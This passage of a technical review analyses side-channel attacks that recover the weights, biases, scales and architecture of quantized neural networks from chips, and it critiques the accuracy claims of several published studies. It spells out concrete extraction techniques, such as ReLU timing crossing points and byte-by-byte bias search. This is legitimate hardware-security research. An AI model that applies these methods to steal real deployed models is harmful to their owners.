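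Ganesan and colleagues compare this with *CSI NN*, which used several hundred traces to recover approximate weights. They attribute the improvement partly to fixed-point numbers and partly to recording power consumption, which is less noisy than electromagnetic emissions. The experiment cannot separate the two effects, and the chips also differed. It is weak evidence about INT8 in particular, because the benchmark networks in the same work use 16-bit values, each with 65,536 candidates.

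The number of traces needed to recover integer weights varies far more than the number of bits can explain. The Cortex-M0+ attack took 100 traces, the 8-bit network in *CSI NN* took 10,000 to 50,000, and Horvath and colleagues needed about 300,000 for an 8-bit weight on a Jetson graphics processor. By the formula above, going from 8-bit to 32-bit weights should only quadruple the number of traces. The measurement noise and how the chip and its software carry out the multiplication seem to matter much more than the weight format.

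Comparing formats on the same chip avoids part of this problem. In *Leaky Nets*, Maji, Banerjee and Chandrakasan (2021) attacked floating-point, fixed-point and binary networks on an 8-bit microcontroller and found similar leaks on two 32-bit processors. They mostly used timing, read from the power trace, and so avoided correlation. Their attacker chooses the inputs freely.

The fixed-point attack relies on the ReLU function, which on these chips takes a different amount of time for negative and positive sums. The attacker sets all but one of a neuron's inputs to zero, raises the remaining one from 0 to 255 and notes the value at which the timing changes. In the paper's example, the weights have 4 bits and the bias is 108. For a weight of −3, the sum is 108 − 3 × input, which reaches zero at an input of 36. For a weight of −7, the sum drops below zero at an input of 16.

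The attacker starts without knowing the bias or the weights. A single crossing point fits several combinations of bias and weight, but all the weights of a neuron share the same bias, so the attacker can combine their crossing points to narrow the options. In the example, the crossing points 108, 36, 16, 14 and 18 fit only a bias of 108 and weights of −1, −3, −7, −8 and −6. A positive weight can't bring a positive sum down to zero, so the attacker first uses a known negative weight to make the sum negative. An input of 200 on the weight −1 gives 108 − 200 = −92, and a weight of 4 then brings the sum back to zero at an input of 23. A weight of 0 has no crossing point in either test.

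Binary weights were easier still. On the tested chips, multiplying by −1 takes longer than multiplying by 1, so the attacker can read all the weights from the multiplication times. Floating-point weights took the most work. The attacker has to measure how long the chip takes to multiply various fractions and use these times to identify the leading fraction bits of each weight. Finding the exponents then takes up to three rounds of crossing points. The result is correct only up to a common factor, which does not change the class the network chooses.

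Maji and colleagues tested all three attacks on a two-layer network for handwritten digits. They recovered the fixed-point and binary parameters exactly and the floating-point ones with an error of less than 1%. This is the best direct evidence that lower precision helps the attacker, though only for this kind of timing attack and with fixed-point weights smaller than INT8. With wider weights, many values can share the same crossing point. For example, with a bias of 108, every weight from −54 to −107 first brings the sum to zero or below at an input of 2, so the attacker would need to test other inputs to tell these 54 values apart. The attack also fails if the software takes the same time for negative and positive sums.

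Integers also make correlation attacks easier because adding them involves no rounding, so changing a weight by one always changes the sum unless the input is zero. In half precision, the next number after 8 is 8.0078, so adding a product of 0.001 or 0.002 to a running sum of 8 leaves it at 8, and an attacker cannot tell from the trace which product the chip added. In simulation, Qaiss and colleagues could not recover every half-precision weight of an eight-layer image classifier exactly, even with 150,000 noise-free traces, partly because different weights can produce the same rounded sum.

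### Where integers are harder to attack

Quantization also removes some leaks. The microcontrollers that Maji and colleagues tested do floating-point arithmetic in software, and its duration depends on the numbers. But they multiply integers in hardware, so the attack on fixed-point weights had to use ReLU instead. Ganesan and colleagues describe another timing attack that works only on floating-point networks, because it relies on a special way of storing results very close to zero that integers don't have. On one x86 processor, a multiplication with such a result takes 124 cycles instead of 10. An attacker can vary the input until the multiplication slows down, then calculate the weight from that input.

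The doubling problem, which makes 3 and 6 tie when the attack uses only the product, is also worse for integers. Floating-point weights that differ by a factor of two, such as 1.43 and 0.715, give products with different exponents. Doubling the weight raises or lowers the exponent's Hamming weight depending on the input, so more traces can separate the two weights, as they did in *Guess My Weight*.

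A more serious obstacle is that chips can easily process narrow numbers in groups. A 32-bit register holds four 8-bit weights. On chips that sum four products in a single step, guessing the four weights together means testing 256⁴ combinations, or about 4.3 billion, the same number as for one single-precision weight. In the first layer, an attacker who chooses the inputs can set three of the four inputs to the integer 0 and test the remaining weight alone. This does not work in deeper layers, where the attacker cannot set the inputs individually. Results from microcontroller code that processes one weight at a time are therefore weak evidence about chips that group weights this way.

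The biases of an INT8 network usually keep 32 bits, so each still has about 4.3 billion possible values. But there are far fewer biases than weights, typically one per neuron or output channel, and an attacker may be able to narrow down each bias's value in stages, as with a floating-point weight.

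## What else must be recovered before the copied network runs?

An attacker who has recovered every 8-bit weight still cannot run the network. The copy also has to arrange the layers correctly, add the right bias to each sum and shrink the result back to 8 bits by the right factor. For a network in Google's 8-bit format, the missing pieces are:

| Item | How the attacker gets it |
|---|---|
| Layer types, sizes and connections | Public if the maker used a standard design, otherwise measured |
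| Bit width | Public for most runtimes and chips, measured on configurable hardware |
| Zero point of the weights | Public (always 0) |
| Zero points of the activations | Usually −128 after a ReLU, otherwise one of 256 values to measure |
| Scales | Public for a few operations, otherwise measured as one multiplier per layer or output channel |
| Biases | Measured, 32 bits each |
| Correction for the input zero point | Computed from the weights and the zero point |
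| Batch normalization | Nothing to recover if the converter folded it into the weights and biases |

Google's specification fixes some of these values. Softmax, the function that turns a classifier's final scores into probabilities, always has an output scale of 1/256. Pooling layers, which shrink an image by keeping the maximum or average of each small patch, have the same scale and zero point at input and output. Most other activations can have any zero point from −128 to 127. But the smallest possible value after a ReLU is 0, so a converter that fits the integer range to the data will normally put the zero point at −128.

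Batch normalization is a step that adjusts the range of each channel in a layer's output to make training more stable. Once training is over, it multiplies each output y by a constant c and adds a constant d. *Integer Quantization for Deep Learning Inference* (2020) gives the formulas for absorbing both constants into the layer before it:

new weight = c × weight

new bias = c × bias + d

Normalization multiplies each channel's output by a number c and adds a number d. A converter can fold this step into the preceding layer by multiplying the weights and bias by c, then adding d to the bias. With c = 2 and d = 0.3, a weight of 0.25 becomes 0.5 and a bias of 0.1 becomes 0.5. *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization* explains that folding removes the normalization step from the deployed network entirely. If the converter folds before it rounds, the integers on the device already include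 the normalization. Qaiss and colleagues left out each channel's four normalization parameters in their simulated attack on floating-point networks, but a folded INT8 network doesn't have these parameters to recover.

Folding normalization into the weights does not suit every network. *Memory-Driven Mixed Low Precision Quantization For Enabling Deep Network Inference On Microcontrollers* (2019) reports that training a 4-bit image classifier collapsed when folding was combined with a single scale per layer, because folding can drastically change the range of the weights. Its method instead puts the normalization into a separate multiplier and bias for each channel, so the attacker must recover those too.

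### The architecture and the bit width

The attacker must know the network's architecture before recovering any weights. If the product uses a published design, the attacker only has to identify which one. *Time to Leak*, a timing attack on Intel's Neural Compute Stick 2 (a USB accelerator), works this way. Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) note in *TPUXtract* that this attack recovers the layout of commonly used networks but only works on models the attacker already knows.

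Kurian and colleagues also wanted to recover unfamiliar designs. They attacked Google's Edge TPU, a commercial accelerator whose internal workings are not public. They recorded the chip's electromagnetic emissions while it ran the target network, then ran their own networks on the same device, one for each plausible setting of the first layer. There were 5,528 settings: 432 for ordinary convolutions, 48 for depthwise convolutions (which filter each channel separately), 48 for pooling and 5,000 for fully connected layers. They chose the setting whose trace correlated best with the target's, fixed it as the first layer and tried all the settings again for the second.

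Later layers depend on earlier ones here too, because the number of filters in one layer changes the size of the next layer's input and therefore its trace. Guessing two layers together would mean testing about 30 million combinations, while guessing them one after the other takes about 11,000 tests. Each layer took about three hours, so a 28-layer network would take three and a half days, and the largest network tested, a 242-layer object detector, would take about a month.

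Kurian and colleagues report recovering the layer settings of 18 real networks with an average accuracy of 99.91%. They based this figure on how many settings would have to be changed to turn the recovered description into the true one. For 14 of the 18 networks, none would. In MobileNet V2, an image classifier with 308 settings, the attack got one wrong, finding 963 neurons in a layer that has 965. The attack does not recover any weights or biases, so the 99.91% does not measure the accuracy of a stolen model. A network with a perfectly recovered architecture and random weights would classify images no better than chance.

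The figure also leaves out part of the architecture. Seventeen of the 18 networks contain layers that combine the outputs of two earlier layers, and the trace does not directly show where the second input comes from. If the layer adds its inputs, the attacker can set each candidate layer's weights to zero in turn and watch for a drop in activity, but this requires tampering with the target network. If the layer joins its inputs end to end, this method fails. In the evaluation, Kurian and colleagues assumed that the attacker guesses these connections correctly. They also assumed that the attacker can load other networks onto the device, which locked firmware may prevent.

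The Edge TPU only runs networks converted fully to 8 bits, so the attacker already knows the bit width. On an FPGA, the developer chooses the bit width. Lomet, Salvador and colleagues (2025) inferred it from power measurements in *Side-Channel Extraction of Dataflow AI Accelerator Hardware Parameters*. They used FINN, a framework that gives each layer its own circuit so that all layers can work on different images at the same time. They built eight versions of an accelerator for recognizing handwritten digits, which combined 4-bit or 6-bit numbers with four degrees of parallelism. FINN calls this parallelism setting folding, which is unrelated to the folding of batch normalization.

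The researchers recorded 800 traces of each version and trained a classifier to tell the versions apart. From a single new trace, it identified the parallelism in 99.7% of cases and the bit width in more than 93.7%. Averaging four traces raised both figures to 99.96%. The attacker does not need to know the inputs, but has to place a sensor circuit on the same FPGA and know all the possible configurations. The experiment therefore shows that an attacker can distinguish between two known bit widths, neither of them 8. Knowing the bit width and parallelism would still help an attack on the weights, because the bit width determines how many possible values each weight has, and the parallelism determines how many multiplications disturb the measurement at once.

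### What a wrong scale does

The chip does not use the three scales of a layer separately, but combines them into a single multiplier. Many combinations of scales give the same multiplier, so the attacker cannot work out the individual scales from the integer arithmetic, and the copy does not need them. In the example neuron from the first section, the multiplier was 0.02 and the output zero point −128. The table shows what happens to five possible sums if the attacker gets the multiplier wrong:

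| Sum, including the bias | Output with the correct 0.02 | Output with 0.08 | Output with 0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2,050 | −128 | −128 | −128 |
| 1,000 | −108 | −48 | −126 |
| 3,450 | −59 | 127 | −121 |
| 6,000 | −8 | 127 | −116 |
| 12,000 | 112 | 127 | −104 |

If the multiplier is four times too large, every sum above about 3,200 becomes 127, the upper limit, so the next layer receives the same value for all of them. If it is ten times too small, the outputs use only about 26 of the 256 available values. For example, sums of 3,300 and 3,700 both become −121 instead of −62 and −54.

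Smaller errors in the multiplier distort the next layer's outputs, because its biases do not scale with its inputs. Suppose a neuron there has a weighted sum of 2,000 and a bias of −1,500, so the total is 500 and the neuron is active. If a wrong multiplier halves all its inputs, the total becomes 1,000 − 1,500 = −500, and ReLU sets it to zero. A wrong multiplier matters less in the last layer of a classifier. If all the scores share it, their order and the chosen class stay the same, unless rounding or the upper limit makes two scores equal.

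Jacob and colleagues store the multiplier as a 32-bit integer between about 1.07 and 2.15 billion, together with a bit shift, so the integer alone has more than a billion possible values. But the output has only 8 bits, so a 0.1% error in the multiplier changes a result by at most about a quarter of a step before rounding. In principle, the attacker can measure the multiplier in the same way as a weight, because once the weights and bias are known, the attacker can compute the sum that the device multiplies by this secret constant. The attacker can test the leading bits first and stop when the remaining ones hardly affect the output.

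An attacker can also check the recovered weights against the way converters choose scales. *Kraken* (2026) points out that the scale commonly comes from the largest absolute weight, so at least one quantized weight must lie at the end of the range. In Google's format, a channel with its own scale would then contain at least one 127 or −127. A weight that large exposes the doubling error described in the second section. The check is weaker if a whole layer shares one scale, because only the channel with the largest weight has to reach the limit.

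### Why biases are a separate problem

The attacker usually has to recover the weights before the biases, because correlation requires a value that changes predictably from trace to trace. A weight is multiplied by a known input, so the product changes with the input. A bias is the same in every run, so the attacker can detect it only through its effect on a sum that changes. Once the weights are known, the attacker calculates the weighted sum for every trace and tests which bias best explains the total.

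This works only if the chip adds the bias last. If it loads the bias into the accumulator first, every partial sum contains the unknown constant, and the attacker has to find the bias before the first weight or together with it. The bias's format also varies. *Bias in MobileNet V2 int8 model*, an answer on the forum for the machine-learning framework PyTorch, describes two of the framework's libraries for quantized networks. QNNPACK converts the bias to a 32-bit integer and adds it to the intermediate sum, while FBGEMM keeps it as a floating-point number and adds it to the result of the finished matrix multiplication.

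If the bias is a 32-bit integer, the attacker can search for it one byte at a time. Binary addition works from right to left, so the lowest 8 bits of the total depend only on the lowest 8 bits of the sum and of the bias. The attacker can test 256 values for those bits, then 256 for the next eight, and so on, for 1,024 guesses in all. The range of realistic values is also much smaller than 32 bits allow. In the example neuron, the bias has a scale of 0.0002, so biases between −10 and 10 correspond to only about 100,000 integers. If the runtime has merged the bias with the correction for the zero point, the attacker will find their sum, 820, instead of 500 and 320 separately, and the copy can use 820 directly.

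The best evidence that biases are hard to recover comes from floating-point networks. *A Practical Introduction to Side-Channel Extraction of Deep Neural Network Parameters* (Joud, Moëllic and colleagues, 2022) reports an attack on 5,000 simulated neurons, each with two to eight inputs and a bias added after the weighted sum. Among the parameters whose sign the attack got right, it recovered 96.8% of the weights to within 0.001, but only 35.8% of the biases. Even with a tolerance of 0.1, it missed almost a fifth of the biases.

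They suggest that the cause is rounding, which can hide a small bias in a large floating-point sum just as it hides a small product. This obstacle should disappear in an INT8 network, but they did not test one. They expected each bias in a quantized network to have only 256 possible values, as each weight does. That estimate is too optimistic for runtimes that keep biases at 32 bits.

An error in a bias is also more harmful than an equally large error in a single product. A convolution adds the same bias at every position in the image, so a wrong bias shifts all the outputs in the same direction and the errors do not average out. Jacob and colleagues give this as the reason for storing biases in 32 bits. If the attacker leaves out the bias of 500 in the example neuron, its output drops by ten steps for every input, except where the output hits a limit.

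Several weight-recovery experiments do not address recovering biases. *Guess My Weight* set all biases to zero, and Joud and colleagues note that *CSI NN* does not mention recovering them. The timing attack in *Leaky Nets*, however, finds a neuron's bias and weights together.

### Why recovery has to go layer by layer

The attacker has to calculate the second layer's inputs from the recovered first layer, so they must recover all of the first layer, including its biases, multipliers and zero points, before starting on the second.

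Errors in this procedure can spread from layer to layer, which Joud and colleagues call the snowball effect. A badly wrong weight gives its neuron a wrong output. In a fully connected network, that output enters every neuron of the next layer, so the attacker tests all the weights there against wrong inputs. The resulting errors then affect the layer after that. A missing bias can start the same process even if all the weights are right. Joud and colleagues describe the effect as a consequence of how such networks compute, but did not measure how quickly the errors grow.

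Their own method is meant to prevent this by recovering 32-bit floating-point weights very precisely. It first tests combinations of the 8 exponent bits and the 8 leading fraction bits within a plausible range, such as 0 to 5, and keeps the five candidates that correlate best with the traces. It then tests evenly spaced values in a narrow interval around each of the five and again keeps the best. In their simulations, the interval shrank from 5 to 0.05, then to 0.001 and finally to 0.00002. With 1,000 simulated traces per weight, this recovered a single weight to within a millionth in 94% of cases at the lowest noise level and 87% at the highest.

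They then measured a Cortex-M7, a fast 32-bit microcontroller with dedicated floating-point hardware, through its unopened package. In each experiment, they averaged 50 runs to obtain one trace:

| Target on the Cortex-M7 | Weights | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron with four inputs | 4, positive | Largest error about 0.0000004 |
| One layer of five neurons | 20, positive and negative | Average error about 0.000001, all signs correct |
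| Five layers in sequence | 64, all positive | Largest error about 0.000007 |

The five-layer result shows on real hardware that an attacker can pass recovered values from one layer to the next without errors building up. But the network was made for the experiment, with 17 neurons, no biases and no negative weights. It was untrained, so it has no task accuracy to compare. Joud and colleagues wrote the software themselves and turned off compiler optimization so that the chip stored every result in memory, where it leaks. They also assumed that the attacker knows the architecture and can use an identical device to learn when each calculation happens.

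The signs of weights are harder to recover in deeper layers because ReLU leaves only inputs that are zero or positive, so correlation on a floating-point product cannot show whether the weight is positive or negative. Joud and colleagues checked whether each new product made the running sum grow or shrink to determine whether neighbouring weights had the same sign, then used the ReLU output to choose between the two remaining options. In simulation, 91.6% of the weights received the right sign, but only 78.8% of the neurons had all their signs right, so about one neuron in five would pass wrong values to the next layer. On hardware, they tested signs only within a single neuron and a single layer.

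They do not claim to recover a complete trained network. They left three problems to future work: recovering biases on real hardware, recovering networks with both positive and negative weights in several layers, and recovering quantized models from standard runtimes such as TensorFlow Lite. They expected the weights of quantized models to be easier to recover, but listed the scaling factor as another value to recover.

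Qaiss and colleagues later measured how errors spread in simulated 16-bit floating-point networks and found that the effect was milder than snowballing. Convolutions and max pooling made wrong values more common, because each output depends on several inputs and one wrong input can be enough to change it. ReLU and batch normalization made wrong values rarer. For instance, if the correct value and the wrong one are both negative, ReLU turns both into zero. They think going back to correct earlier weights is unlikely to help much, because small errors rarely cause later ones.

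Large errors still spread, but they can be easier to notice. In the deeper networks that Qaiss and colleagues attacked, correlation could return a filter with all its signs reversed. This makes the next layer's correlations much lower for the weights that use that filter's output, so the attacker can detect the mistake and flip the signs back. This check doesn't work for the last layer, but a reversed filter there makes the copy consistently misclassify one class, so a few labelled images of each class are enough to find and correct it.

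An INT8 network should also tolerate some small errors, because it rounds every layer's output to 8 bits. With the example's multiplier of 0.02, one output step corresponds to 50 units of the sum, so a bias that is off by 5 changes roughly one output in ten, and only by one step. But a neuron in the next layer may add up hundreds of these outputs, so its calculated sum would be slightly wrong in almost every trace. These small errors may only add noise to the attack on the next layer, whereas a bias that is off by 500 shifts almost every output by ten steps.

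## How accurate was the GoogleNet model recovered from OpenVINO?

The best copy of GoogleNet that Jap and colleagues recovered chose the right label for 61.36% of test images, against 62.36% for the original. They simulated every trace in the attack rather than measuring a device running the network. A program calculated the signal that each multiplication or addition would give off under an assumed leakage model, then added random noise. The result therefore shows how well the statistical analysis can work when the signal behaves as assumed.

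### What the simulation contained

GoogleNet v1, also known as Inception v1, is an image classifier that Google developed for a 2014 competition that used labelled photographs from 1,000 ImageNet categories. Jap and colleagues took a quantized version with about 6.8 million parameters from OpenVINO's public model collection and scored the copies with OpenVINO's accuracy checker. They report top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the network's first choice is correct, and top-5 accuracy, the share for which the correct label is among its first five choices.

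The network and the scoring came from OpenVINO, but the leakage was simulated without OpenVINO's code. The signal for a weight came from its product with an input, and the signal for a bias from the sum of the bias and the weighted inputs. Each attack used 100,000 simulated traces with random inputs.

The noise had a variance of 0.5 in every experiment, or a standard deviation of about 0.7 bits. If the 16 bits of a product were independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, the signal would have a variance of 4 and the signal-to-noise ratio would be 8. The correct candidate would then correlate with the traces at about 0.94, with a random scatter of only 0.003 over 100,000 traces. Noise this small can hardly cause a wrong answer, so most of the errors must come from something else, such as tied candidates or a mismatch between the real leakage and the attacker's model of it.

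Real devices are noisier than the OpenVINO study assumed. On the Cortex-M4 microcontroller in *Guess My Weight*, the noise at the most closely examined moment had a standard deviation two to three times the effect of one bit. To reproduce an attack on a Jetson graphics processor, Qaiss and colleagues had to assume noise of 850 bits, about 1,200 times the value in the OpenVINO study.

### The three scenarios

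Jap and colleagues varied how unequally the bits leak and what the attacker knows about those differences. The bit coefficients average 1. With the smaller of the two variances, 0.09, about two thirds of the coefficients lie between 0.7 and 1.3, so counting bits predicts the signal fairly well. With the larger variance, 1, about two thirds lie between 0 and 2. The study used real hardware only in the preliminary board tests that supplied these variances.

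In two of the scenarios, the attacker cannot profile the device and simply counts bits. The third gives the attacker the exact coefficient of every bit, which is the best possible outcome of profiling. Jap and colleagues tested each scenario on 250 randomly generated weights and 250 randomly generated biases, then on the whole of GoogleNet:

| Measure | Original | Nearly equal bits, no profiling | Very unequal bits, no profiling | Very unequal bits, perfect profiling |
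|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial weights recovered exactly | – | 80.7% | 33.5% | 46.7% |
| Mean error of a trial weight | – | 1.86 | 1.04 | 2 |
| Trial biases recovered exactly | – | 29.6% | 7.6% | 100% |
| Mean error of a trial bias | – | 0.19 | 26,014.7 | 0 |
| GoogleNet, top-1 accuracy | 62.36% | 61.36% | 0.10% | 59.29% |
| GoogleNet, top-5 accuracy | 84.91% | 84.27% | 0.50% | 84.74% |

The well-known figure of one percentage point applies to the scenario in which the bits leak nearly equally. When the bits leak very unequally, an attacker who only counts bits gets a useless copy. It is about as accurate as random guessing, which with 1,000 categories is right about 0.10% of the time on the first try and 0.50% within five.

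The attacker with perfect profiling recovers a working copy from the same kind of chip. The copy loses 3.07 points of top-1 accuracy but only 0.17 points of top-5 accuracy, so the correct label usually stays in the top five even when it is no longer ranked first. Its top-5 accuracy is higher than that of the copy with nearly equal bits.

The recovery rates and the accuracy figures come from different experiments. Jap and colleagues do not report what share of GoogleNet's weights they recovered. If the recovery rates applied to the whole network, the copy with 61.36% accuracy would contain about 1.3 million wrong weights, and the copy with 59.29% accuracy would contain about 3.6 million.

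The researchers also repeated the GoogleNet attack five times in each scenario, but they report only one pair of accuracy figures per scenario and don't say how much the results varied. In their conclusion, they call the headline result the "top model recovered", which could mean the best scenario or the best repetition. If it means the best repetition, a typical recovered model would be less accurate than the headline result.

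### Why one copy failed completely

The size of the weight errors cannot explain the collapse, because the failed copy comes from the scenario with the smallest mean weight error, 1.04 steps. Over 250 trials, that adds up to 260 steps, and a single weight of 65 recovered with the wrong sign would account for 130 of them. About two thirds of the trial weights were wrong, by an average of only 1.6 steps if the mean counts correct weights as zero. With nearly equal bits, fewer weights were wrong, but they were off by almost 10 steps on average, and that copy worked.

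The bias errors show a different pattern. Their mean was zero with perfect profiling and 0.19 with nearly equal bits, and the copy worked in both scenarios. In the scenario where the copy failed, the mean bias error was about 26,000. Bias errors can be this large because biases have a much wider range than 8-bit weights, which can never be off by more than 255. Getting only bit 15 of a bias wrong changes it by 32,768.

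In the example neuron from the first section, the multiplier that converts sums into outputs is 0.02. A bias error of 26,000 would shift the output by 520 steps, but the 8-bit range spans 255. The neuron would be stuck at −128 or 127 whatever the input. With a multiplier ten times smaller, the shift would still be 52 steps, a fifth of the range. In a convolution, one such error can distort an entire channel. A network with many channels stuck at a limit passes on very little information about the picture, which would explain an accuracy no better than guessing.

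Jap and colleagues attribute the failure to the attacker's leakage model, which did not match how the bits leaked. That mismatch would have caused the errors in the biases. But they do not identify which of the wrong parameters ruined the network, and the trial results suggest that it was the biases.

This is an inference from averages. A single bias that was off by 6.5 million would produce the same mean over 250 trials as 250 biases that were each off by 26,000, and Jap and colleagues give no median or distribution. The weights recovered from GoogleNet may also have been much worse than the trial weights. Putting the correct biases into the failed copy and measuring its accuracy again would show how much of the lost accuracy was due to the wrong biases, but they report no such test.

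If the inference is right, recovering more weights correctly would help an attacker little while the biases remain badly wrong. The experiments on other networks that recovered only weights, or set all biases to zero, would also have left out the parameters most likely to ruin the copy's accuracy.

### Figures that do not fit together

Some of the published numbers cannot be right as they stand. With nearly equal bits, the attack recovered 29.6% of the trial biases exactly, so 70.4% were wrong. If biases are integers, each wrong one is off by at least 1, so the mean error must be at least 0.70, but the reported mean is 0.19.

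The biases may have been floating-point numbers, as in some runtimes, or the two figures may use different units. Jap and colleagues do not give the format or range of the biases, or the candidates they tested. They describe the parameters of quantized models as normally 8-bit, but 8-bit biases could not have a mean error of 26,014.7. If that error is in real-valued units rather than integer steps, it would be even more destructive, so the bias errors are destructive in either unit.

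A smaller problem is that the weight-recovery rates are not possible with 250 trials. Every rate would have to be a multiple of 0.4%, but 80.7% would mean 201.75 correct weights, and the other two rates do not give whole numbers either. The rates may be averages over several sets of trials.

Jap and colleagues also give the average of the bit coefficients as 1 in the description of the scenarios and as 0 elsewhere. They are much more likely to have used 1. With an average of 0, about half of the bits would lower the signal when set, so counting bits would predict very little. Lowering the variance from 1 to 0.09 would then weaken the leakage without changing its pattern, and correlation ignores the overall scale of the signal. An attacker who counts bits could hardly recover 80.7% of the weights from such a signal.

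Perfect profiling recovered only 46.7% of the weights, which is harder to explain. An attacker who knows every coefficient can break ties such as the one between 3 and 6, and should recover nearly all of the weights with so little noise and so many traces. An attacker who counts bits recovered 80.7% on a chip with nearly equal leakage.

Jap and colleagues mention the drop but do not explain it. Taken literally, their formula for the profiled model adds random noise to the attacker's predictions as well as to the signal. This would lower all the correlations, but with 100,000 traces it should rarely change which candidate ranks first. The simulation may have contained an error, or a restriction they don't describe. Until someone explains the drop, the 46.7% is poor evidence of what profiling can achieve. Perfect profiling did help with the biases, as expected, raising exact recovery from 7.6%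 to 100%.

### How well the trial weights represent a network

Jap and colleagues describe the trial weights only as randomly generated. The reported errors make it doubtful that every value from −128 to 127 was equally likely. If it was, and all the inputs were non-negative, the doubling problem would give an attacker who counts bits a mean error of about 9, even if the attacker always chose the best member of each tied group. The reported means for this attacker are 1.86 and 1.04. The trial weights may have clustered near zero, as trained weights usually do, or some of the inputs may have been negative.

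When the attack mistakes a weight for double its value, the error is as large as the weight itself. Mistaking 2 for 4 is an error of 2 steps, while mistaking 60 for 120 is an error of 60. The same attack would therefore produce different mean errors on evenly spread weights and on those of a trained network.

The GoogleNet experiment used a trained network. Qaiss and colleagues criticize earlier attacks for targeting networks with random weights, which behave differently. In their half-precision simulations, the outputs of random-weight networks either overflowed or shrank towards zero, and the attack recovered no weights correctly from the fourth or fifth convolutional layer onwards. In a trained network, the attack could still recover weights from much deeper layers.

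### Whether errors passed from layer to layer

In Jap and colleagues' method, the attacker calculates each layer's inputs from the layers already recovered, but it is unclear from their account whether they did this in the GoogleNet experiment. They may instead have attacked every layer with correct or freshly generated inputs. In that case, the copy would contain the errors made on individual parameters, but no errors caused by earlier ones.

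The amount of computation raises the same question. Testing 256 candidates against 100,000 traces for each of 6.8 million parameters takes about 174 trillion predictions for each of the fifteen copies. If every weight had the same inputs and bit coefficients, a simulation could avoid nearly all of this work by attacking each of the 256 possible weight values once and looking up the result for every weight in the network. With that shortcut, errors in one layer would not affect the next. Jap and colleagues do not state whether they used it.

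Attacks do worse in simulations that pass errors from one layer to the next. In simulations without noise, Qaiss and colleagues needed 20,000 traces to copy an 11-layer image classifier with its original accuracy. For ResNet-18, a widely used classifier in which they count 21 layers, even 200,000 noise-free traces were not enough. Those networks used half-precision numbers, whose rounding causes errors that integers avoid, so the figures do not apply directly to GoogleNet. They still make it risky to assume that 100,000 noisy traces would be enough to recover every layer of a deep network.

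The choice of inputs may also have affected accuracy. Jap and colleagues fed the network random inputs to obtain random values at each neuron. Qaiss and colleagues found that random images led to more wrong weights than natural images in nearly every layer, and that the gap widened with depth. They suggest that natural images produce more varied values in the deeper layers. If Jap and colleagues passed random images through the whole network, their attack should have been less accurate in those layers. If they generated each layer's inputs separately, they would have avoided this problem, but a real attacker could not do the same.

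### What the attack took for granted

The attack is much easier in simulation than on many real chips because the simulated signal depends on a single product at a known moment. No neighbouring multipliers interfere, and the attacker doesn't have to align traces. On chips that never expose an isolated product, the attacker would have to target partial sums instead.

The attack also recovers only weights and biases. Jap and colleagues do not describe recovering the scales and zero points, so the copies presumably used the originals. The copies also used the original layer arrangement, which is easier to justify because Google published the design.

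Jap and colleagues tested one network at one noise level, so their results cannot show how accuracy falls as noise grows or whether a smaller network would tolerate the same errors. They conclude that 8-bit storage makes parameter recovery much more precise, but they did not attack a floating-point version of GoogleNet for comparison.

They did not measure fidelity either. A copy with 61.36% accuracy could agree with the original on anywhere from 24% to 99% of the images. At 99%, the copy would repeat all of the original's mistakes and add its own on 1% of the images. At 24%, the two networks would be right about largely different images and would never make the same mistake. High agreement is more likely because the copy's parameters came from the original, but the accuracy figures alone do not establish it. This is a serious gap for an attacker who wants to use the copy to find images that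 fool the original.

### Later work by the same researchers

*Guess My Weight* cites a version of the study, with Lehocký as first author, published in the proceedings of the 2025 International Conference on Availability, Reliability and Security. Breier and Hou worked on both studies, and *Guess My Weight* is the closest thing to a hardware follow-up. It used real power measurements, but its attack recovered only one weight and involved neither quantization nor OpenVINO. The researchers name deeper layers and other network configurations as the next step.

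No one has yet published measurements confirming the GoogleNet result on a device. In 2026, Qaiss and colleagues knew of no attack that had recovered all the layers of a realistic trained network from edge hardware.

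## How many wrong weights can a recovered model tolerate?

In one simulation, a copy was as accurate as the original even though many weights in one of its layers were wrong. In another, reversing the signs of fewer than one weight in 4,000 was enough to make the model stop recognizing a whole category of images. The share of wrong weights predicts accuracy poorly because it doesn't reflect how large the errors are, which layers contain them, or whether their effects add up or cancel out.

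### From weight errors to output noise

Leaving out the bias, a neuron with n inputs computes the sum

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

If the attacker recovers each weight wᵢ with an error eᵢ, the copy's sum differs from the original's by

d = e₁x₁ + e₂x₂ + … + eₙxₙ

Suppose the errors average zero and are independent of each other and of the inputs. Squaring d produces terms such as e₁²x₁² and cross terms such as e₁e₂x₁x₂. The cross terms are positive as often as negative and average zero, which leaves

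average of d² = mean squared weight error × (x₁² + x₂² + … + xₙ²)

If the weights also average zero and are independent, the same steps give

average of y² = mean squared weight × (x₁² + x₂² + … + xₙ²)

The inputs cancel when one divides the first result by the second:

noise / signal = mean squared weight error / mean squared weight

Take a layer whose typical (root-mean-square) weight is 30 integer steps, so the mean squared weight is 900:

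| Errors | Mean squared error | Noise as a share of signal variance |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of weights off by 2 | 0.2 × 2² = 0.8 | 0.09% |
| 20% of weights doubled | 0.2 × 30² = 180 | 20% |
| 5% of weights with the wrong sign | 0.05 × 60² = 180 | 20% |

The first two copies both have a weight-recovery rate of 80%, but one has more than 200 times as much noise as the other. The manufacturer's rounding already causes errors of up to half a step, with a mean square of 1/12 of a squared step, or 0.009% of the signal variance. Getting a fifth of the weights wrong by 2 steps adds about ten times as much noise, which is still less than 0.1% of the signal variance.

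The noise from wrong weights compounds across layers. If each layer adds noise equal to a fraction r of the signal, the total after L layers is roughly (1 + r)^L − 1. Over ten layers, 0.09% per layer grows to 0.9% of the signal, while 20% per layer grows to more than 500%. This estimate ignores ReLU, which removes some errors.

No formula converts weight errors into lost accuracy, because the loss depends on how far the winning class is ahead of the others. In *Fault Injection and Safe-Error Attack for Extraction of Embedded Neural Network Models*, Hector, Moëllic and colleagues (2023) simulated an 8-bit classifier for CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour pictures in ten categories. They changed single bits of the stored weights from 0 to 1 and checked whether the output scores changed. On average, 1,656 of the 715,520 weight bits affected the scores when the network gave one category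 the maximum score, compared with 55,388 when it divided the score between categories. Weight errors should therefore do most of their damage on pictures that the original model already classifies with low confidence.

### Which errors do the most damage

The eight bits of a signed weight are worth −128, 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. An error in the top bit changes the weight by 128 and adds as much noise as 16,384 errors in the lowest bit. If 1% of the weights in the example layer had a wrong top bit, the noise would be about 18% of the signal variance.

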